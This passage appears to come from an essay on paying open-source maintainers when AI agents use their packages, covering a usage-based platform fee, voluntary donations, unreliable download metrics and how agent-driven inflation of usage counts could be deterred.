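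Under the "Spotify" proposal from Koren and colleagues, AI platforms would record which packages their agents use and pay the maintainers accordingly, much as the music service pays for streams. This would restore the link between use and reward that is lost when people use packages through AI. In their model, if maintainers had no other income, platforms would have to pay about 84 percent of what a direct visitor used to be worth for each user to keep developers writing as many packages as before AI. If platforms owed a fee for every use, they could save money by having agents write code from scratch. Setting aside a fixed share of their revenue would avoid this, because using another package would not raise the total bill.

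### Whether voluntary giving can be enough

Whitacre proposed something similar to the Spotify model a couple of years earlier, a charge for open source on the bills of large cloud-computing companies. When he discussed it with some of them, he learned how hard it would be to get companies to agree and act. He also notes that many musicians dislike Spotify. He quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, the programmer behind Vouch, who doubts that payments can ever reach a level people consider sufficient unless they are compulsory, like a tax.

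This is the free-rider problem again, and ESLint shows how little income a heavily used project can bring in. Open Collective, a site that handles donations for ESLint, has collected about $1.16 million for it in total. ESLint (2026) counted 2.96 billion downloads in 2025, so that all-time total comes to about 0.04 cents for each of that year's downloads.

Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that giving is growing and that a few large donors can achieve a lot. In 2022, the average GitHub sponsorship from an organisation was nearly 15 times as large as one from an individual. But large donors do not spread their money evenly. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. A tax would make every company contribute, but officials would still have to decide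 who gets the money.

### Weak measures and generated downloads

Andrew Nesbitt objects that bounties, sponsorship markets and formulas based on how many programs use a package all try to put a price on something that never had one. They measure value with numbers that are poor substitutes for what a funder wants to know, including who keeps the package running, how close they are to quitting and whether anyone would read a security report. Left-pad had 2.5 million installations a month and needed almost no work, while a much less popular encryption library might need a full-time maintainer.

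He is right about automatic payment formulas. But a funder can use download counts to identify important packages and then ask their maintainers what they need. This takes more staff time and makes favouritism possible, but it avoids paying large sums for packages that are already finished.

Usage counts will also become less reliable as agents make them easier to inflate. Suppose a scheme divides $1 million a year in proportion to downloads, and genuine users download packages 99 billion times. Someone who uses agents to download their own package another billion times would get 1 percent of the money, or $10,000, at the expense of every other maintainer. People may already be inflating other records of open-source work. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors ask Claude to pick projects, find problems and submit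 fixes so that their GitHub profiles will impress employers.

AI platforms could make fake accounts unprofitable by dividing the maintainers' share of each customer's payment only among the packages that customer's agents use. If a subscription costs $20 a month and the platform sets aside 1 percent for maintainers, a maintainer who opened a fake account would spend $20 to receive at most 20 cents. Maintainers could still write documentation that persuades agents to install packages their users do not need. The platforms would have to look for this themselves, and only they would have complete records of what their agents had used.
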